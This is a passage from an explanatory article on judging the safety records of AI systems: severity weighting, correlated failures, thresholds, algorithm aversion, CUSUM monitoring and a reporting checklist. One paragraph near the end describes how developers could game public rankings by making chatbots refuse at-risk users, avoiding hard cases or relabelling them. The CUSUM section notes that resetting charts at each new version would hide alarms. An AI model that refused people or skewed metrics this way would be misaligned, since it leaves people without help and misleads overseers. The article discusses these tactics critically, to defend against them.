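Insurers could eventually calculate a real incident rate by dividing policyholders' claims by the same policyholders' AI usage. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that would combine public incidents with policyholders' private ones, and partnerships in which model developers would help insurers track how much each policyholder uses AI. The rate would cover only losses that policyholders insure and claim for.

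## Deciding whether a safety record is good enough

Judging whether an incident rate is acceptable requires a standard to compare it with, and the right standard depends on the decision. For example, a hospital choosing between two AI systems needs to know which one does less harm, while a regulator who has just learned of one strange death needs to know whether every copy of the system has the same fault.

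### Weighing incidents by severity

An evaluator can add up incidents of different severity by multiplying each by a weight. In cost-benefit analysis, the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing a minor injury at 0.3% of the value of preventing a death, and preventing a serious injury at 10.5%. The next table applies those weights to invented figures per 100 million miles.

| | Weight | Human drivers | AI fleet |
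|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 0.003 | 200 | 100 |
| Serious injuries | 0.105 | 10 | 6 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **All incidents** | | **211** | **108** |
| **Weighted harm** | | **2.65** | **2.93** |

The AI fleet has about half as many incidents as human drivers but does 11% more weighted harm, because of one additional death. This total is unreliable because it depends on so few deaths. If the fleet has driven only 100 million miles, two deaths are compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, so its weighted harm could be between about 1.2 and 8.2 even if the injury figures are exact. An evaluator should therefore publish the counts at each level of severity next to the weighted total. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own.

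### Total harm and harm avoided

A system can have a lower incident rate than whatever it replaced and still increase total harm if people use it much more. Suppose an AI system gives medical advice 50 million times a year and causes one serious harm per million uses, or 50 in all (invented figures). Ten million of those uses replace consultations with human advisers, who would have caused four serious harms per million, or 40. The AI system's rate is 75% lower, but if the other 40 million uses are new and those users would otherwise have suffered no serious harm, the total rises by 10 a year.

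Some of the new users might have come to harm without any advice, however. If that would have happened to two in every million of them, the system also prevents 80 harms:

**net change = harm by the AI − harm people would have done − harm from going without**

**50 − 40 − 80 = −70**

The sign of the answer depends on the last figure, which no incident record contains.

### When every copy fails together

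Two doctors may make the same mistake, but thousands of copies of one model will all make it under the same conditions. In a hypothetical example, two systems each run in 1,000 hospitals, and each causes an average of 100 deaths a year.

| | Scattered system | Shared-fault system |
|---|---|---|
| How it fails | About 100 separate deaths every year | A 1% chance each year of a fault that kills 10,000 people |
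| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Most likely record after ten years | About 1,000 deaths | No deaths |
| Expected yearly deaths compatible with that record | 94 to 106 | 0 to about 2,600 |

The shared-fault system has a 90% chance of a spotless record after ten years, so anybody who judged by incidents alone would choose it. But ten clean years can't rule out a yearly fault probability as high as 26%. (The bottom row gives a 95% interval for the scattered system and a 95% upper bound for the other.)

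A decision-maker may reject the shared-fault system even if the 1% is exactly right. The scattered system's first deaths are a warning, and its operators can fix the causes before many more people die, whereas the shared-fault system might kill thousands before anyone could switch it off. Ten thousand casualties at once would also overwhelm hospitals. Some governments have built this preference into their rules. The Netherlands' guideline for hazardous installations allows an accident that kills 10 or more people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 100 or more only once in 10 million years, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

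The objection is that a death is equally bad whether or not others die on the same day, so paying more to prevent a disaster than to prevent the same number of separate deaths saves fewer people overall. This is a good argument against treating a large accident as worse merely because it is shocking. It doesn't rebut the practical reasons, which concern how many people die once operators and hospitals have responded.

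Operators can limit the harm from a shared failure by releasing each new version to a few sites first. If only 1% of the hospitals had the faulty version when the fault appeared, it would kill about 100 people instead of 10,000. Staged release doesn't help when something triggers the fault later at every site at once, such as a particular date or a change in a database that all the copies use.

### Acting on a single incident

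People who favour acting on one incident argue that investigating it shows why it happened, whereas a rate shows only how often such incidents happen. One well-documented failure proves that the failure is possible. If the cause is in the design, every copy of the system has the same fault, and more people will be harmed before there are enough cases to be statistically convincing. In aviation, where international rules say the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, investigators can recommend a change after a single crash.

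In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. A single crash provided almost no information about the aircraft's accident rate, but investigators soon learned that one faulty sensor could cause its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

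Those who prefer rates reply that any widely used system will eventually do something terrible, so a rule of withdrawing a system after one terrible incident would remove them all, including those much safer than people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robotaxi fleet causes one injury per million miles where human drivers cause five, and an investigation finds a fault that will injure somebody once in 50 million miles. Stopping the fleet for two months, in which it would have driven 20 million miles, would prevent an expected 0.4 injuries from the fault. If people drove those miles instead, there would be 80 more injuries of other kinds.

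That reply depends on knowing that the fault is rare, which nobody knows just after the first incident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. When Cruise recalled its software, it could only estimate that a similar collision could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range. A short pause to find out how common a fault is can therefore be reasonable even when a long one would not be.

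The two kinds of evidence suit different decisions.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Repair a fault | One incident, if an investigation has found the cause |
| Recall or pause every copy | One incident, an estimate of how often and how badly the fault will recur, and the risk of whatever replaces the system |
| License a system | Its rate against a human baseline, and tests for severe or shared failures |
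| Choose between systems | Rates for the same kinds of cases, with the same definition and reporting |

Developers rarely need to know a system's incident rate before fixing a known fault, because fixing it is worthwhile even if the system is already safer than people, unless the fix is very costly or creates new risks. But one incident is almost never enough to show that a system is less safe than a rival, because the rival may have the same fault and not yet have met the conditions that trigger it.

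### How much safer than people?

The lowest threshold in common use requires a system to do no more harm than the average person. Its defenders point out that every month of delay leaves the work to people who do worse. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND simulated many possible futures for driverless cars. Allowing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver nearly always saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

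An invented example shows what this conclusion depends on. People doing a task harm 100 others a year. Today's AI would harm 80, and a version due in two years would harm 20. Deploying today's AI would prevent 40 harms over those two years. But if an early scandal led to a one-year ban on the better version, people would do the work that year and cause 80 more harms than the better version would have. Waiting is therefore better only if deploying now has more than a 50% chance of causing such a ban.

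A stricter threshold compares the system with a careful person. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A system can't meet this threshold just by being safer than drunk drivers, but the threshold is harder to check because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

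*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that legal, regulatory and ethical questions matter as well as total risk. A hypothetical fleet might cut total road deaths from 100 to 60 while raising pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30. A regulator could reasonably refuse to license it because pedestrians would bear more risk so that people in cars could bear less. This fleet would pass a threshold based on average risk, so such a threshold needs to be paired with a limit on how much risk can increase for any one group.

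The public seems to want a much larger margin. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or human-driven vehicles, then compared the levels that equal shares of people accepted. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable, and half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Liu told Security Technology that some regulators would consider allowing cars that were twice as safe as the average driver, but that this "may be not enough for most people". He also cautioned, in the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that the results came from a single survey and were not conclusive.

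People demand more safety from driverless cars partly because of how they judge their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that people require more safety from a driverless car than from a human driver, and that they overestimate how safely they drive. The safer people thought they were, the more safety they wanted from the car. For example, someone who believes her own risk is half the average will think a car that is 30% safer than average is more dangerous than driving herself. If she is actually an average driver, she will reject a car that is safer than she is.

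Survey answers are a reasonable guide to whether people will ride in driverless cars, but a poor guide to whether the cars should be allowed on the road. A regulator who required cars to be five times as safe as human drivers would keep fleets that were two or three times as safe off the road, and would have to accept the additional deaths that resulted. The dispute may soon matter less, at least for injury crashes, because the 82% reduction that Waymo reports would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe per mile as its human baseline.

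### Losing confidence after seeing a machine err

People also judge a record differently when it belongs to a machine. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. In the largest study, 1,036 people had to predict how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by about 4.3 places on average and the participants by 8.3. Before choosing, some people saw how well the model had done in ten practice rounds, some saw their own results, some saw both, and some saw neither. The data that *Reproducing the original findings* reanalysed give these results:

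| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's errors made people less likely to choose it, even when they could see that their own errors were larger. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of results (82%) saw the model do better. People who watched the model lost confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while people who watched the person lost confidence in the person in only one.

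Some loss of confidence is sensible, because people who expected a nearly perfect model learned that it wasn't one. Their mistake was not applying the same lesson to themselves. Of those who saw both records, 42% still chose the model, so the phrase "people abandon algorithms" overstates the effect.

A later replication of the airline task found a somewhat larger drop, from 67% choosing the model without feedback to 47% after seeing both records. But not every experiment finds this effect. When students in another experiment chose between an investment algorithm and a human fund manager, 56% chose the algorithm at the start and 63% at the end, and mistakes put students off each about equally. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no general preference for human answers to economic questions.

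Part of the difference depends on who people think normally does the work. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a test of college admissions in which either an officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. People rated how serious and worrying the mistake was on a scale from 1 to 6. Among those told that officers normally did this work, the algorithm's mistake scored 5.01 and the officer's identical mistake 4.23. Among those told that algorithms normally did it, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap was 0.31 instead of 0.78. People may therefore tolerate AI failures more as AI becomes common, even if its safety does not change.

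People may also give an AI less credit than a person for the same good record. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher success rate raised people's expectations most when they believed the forecaster was human.

*What is Human in Judgment? (2026)* compared the American public with people at West Point, the US military academy. The public rejected correct advice from a decision aid 45.1% of the time, and people at West Point did so 44.4% of the time. In both groups, this was more common than accepting wrong advice, an error called *automation bias*. These figures may overstate distrust of machines in particular, because some people would have ignored the same advice from a colleague.

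This research gives evaluators a reason to publish human failures in as much detail as the AI's. That may not be enough, because participants in the airline study saw both records side by side and many still chose the worse forecaster. Evidence of improvement might help more. *Watch Me Improve (2021)* found that people relied differently on human and algorithmic advisers after seeing them err, but that showing an adviser's ability to learn offset this difference. Listing what the developer fixed after each incident gives readers that kind of evidence, if the fixes worked.

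### Watching for a rise in incidents

A system that was safe enough when a regulator approved it can get worse. Looking at each month separately is a poor way to detect this, because small counts vary a lot by chance. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up weak evidence from successive months, and hospitals use such charts to monitor surgeons.

Suppose an evaluator expects 2 incidents a month and wants to know if the rate doubles to 4. Each month, the evaluator adds 0.693 for every incident, subtracts 2, and replaces any negative score with zero:

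**new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 0.693 × incidents − 2)**

Both numbers come from the Poisson distribution. The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 4/2, and the 2 is the difference between 4 and 2. Together they measure how much better a rate of 4 fits the month's count than a rate of 2 does. A month with 2 incidents lowers the score by 0.61, and a month with 3 raises it slightly. The floor at zero prevents a long quiet spell from pushing the score so low that it would hide a later rise.

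| Month | Incidents | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 2.08 − 2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.08 + 3.47 − 2 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.54 + 4.16 − 2 | 3.70 |

If the alarm line is 3.5, the chart raises an alarm in the third month. No single month was extraordinary, since even 6 or more incidents would happen by chance in about 1 of every 60 months.

**False alarms.** *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes choosing the alarm line as a trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms. For this example, the trade-off is roughly as follows.

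| Alarm line | Average time to a false alarm if the rate stays at 2 | Average time to an alarm if it doubles to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 3 months |
| 3.5 | 15 years | 5 months |

A regulator who watched 50 such systems with the line at 3.5 would still get about three false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, not a punishment. The investigators should first check for duplicate entries, a burst of press coverage or a change in the definition of an incident, and then look for a fault. If delay could cost lives, the operator can limit the system's use during the investigation.

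The number subtracted has to change with exposure. If the system's use grew so that the expected counts in the three months were 2, 3 and 4, the evaluator would subtract those numbers when testing for a doubling. The same incidents would then give scores of 0.08, 0.54 and 0.70, far below the alarm line. The mix of cases matters too. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, analysed more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that the mix of patients had a considerable effect on false alarms. Someone monitoring a chatbot should recalculate the alarm line if its users start bringing it much harder problems.

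**A new model.** Hospitals also use CUSUM charts to check whether quality has declined after a change of staff or organisation, as *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* explains. Replacing an AI model is a similar change. A developer that released a new version every month and reset the score to zero each time, on the grounds that the old incidents belong to the old model, would almost never see an alarm. In the example, the monthly scores would be 0.08, 1.47 and 2.16, and it would take 8 or more incidents in one month to trigger an alarm.

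It is safer to keep one chart running for the service across all versions and start a separate one for each new version. The new version's chart can begin at half the alarm line, here 1.75, so that it raises an alarm quickly if the version is bad from the start. This also produces more false alarms in the first few months. The expected rate should stay the same unless tests on the same cases justify a new one. If the evaluator adopts the rate the new model shows in its first months, the chart will compare a worse model with its own higher rate.

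### What surgeons did when states published their results

Publishing safety records changes the behaviour of those they cover. In 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and it soon published rates for individual surgeons too. Edward Hannan and colleagues found in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994) that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

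Part of that fall may have come from changes in record-keeping. In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from 6.9% to 17.4% in about two years. Recording more illness lowers a surgeon's adjusted death rate even if the same number of patients die.

Surgeons could also avoid the patients most likely to die. Pennsylvania published similar reports, and Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed doctors there for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). Of the surgeons who answered, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. Surgeons have a reason to refuse such patients if they don't trust the risk adjustment.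 If the adjustment were perfect, they would gain nothing by refusing, because turning away a high-risk patient lowers expected deaths as well as actual ones.

Researchers disagree about the overall effect on patients. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's elderly patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that more patients had to leave the state for surgery. David Dranove and colleagues, in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), studied elderly heart attack patients, including those who never had an operation. They concluded that the report cards in New York and Pennsylvania had shifted surgery towards healthier patients and led to worse outcomes, especially for the sickest. Their approach is better at detecting harm from refusals, because a patient whom every surgeon turns away does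 not appear in records of operations.

An AI developer whose incident rate appears in a public ranking can improve its position by making a chatbot refuse anyone who mentions suicide, keeping robotaxis off difficult streets, or labeling more of its cases as hard. Some refusals are good safety decisions, so the ranking shouldn't penalize every refusal. The ranking's publisher should require developers to report how many cases their systems refused and what kind they were, follow up with a sample of the people turned away, and have somebody outside the company label the cases.

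### A checklist for reporting a safety record

The right-hand column describes an invented AI system that advises emergency departments on whom to send home.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| System, version and period | Version 3, January to June |
| Definition of an incident | A serious medical event within seven days of being sent home |
| Exposure and its source | 200,000 decisions, from hospital logs |
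| Incidents by severity | 240, including 12 deaths |
| Rate and 95% interval | 1.20 per 1,000 decisions (1.05 to 1.36) |
| Share of incidents found, and corrected rate | An audit found 90%, so 1.33 per 1,000 |
| Human baseline, chosen before the results | Doctors at the same hospitals last year, corrected for case mix and missed incidents: 1.60 per 1,000 |
| Rate ratio and interval | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.95), treating the baseline and audit as exact |
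| Net change in total harm | About 53 fewer events than if doctors had made the same decisions |
| Groups that do worse | Patients over 80: rate ratio 1.2 |
| Cases refused or passed to people | 15,000, mostly chest pain; outcomes followed for a random 1,000 |
| Largest failure from a single cause | 9 events in one day, from an outdated drug list that every hospital used |
| Single incidents under investigation | 2, with causes and repairs to follow |
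| Monitoring rule and who acts on an alarm | CUSUM chart for a doubled rate; the hospitals' safety board can suspend use |
| Who produced the figures, and what outsiders can check | The developer; auditors have the logs |
| Verdict, with a forecast to score later | Keep using it for patients under 80; 85% confident that their rate ratio will stay below 1 over the next six months |
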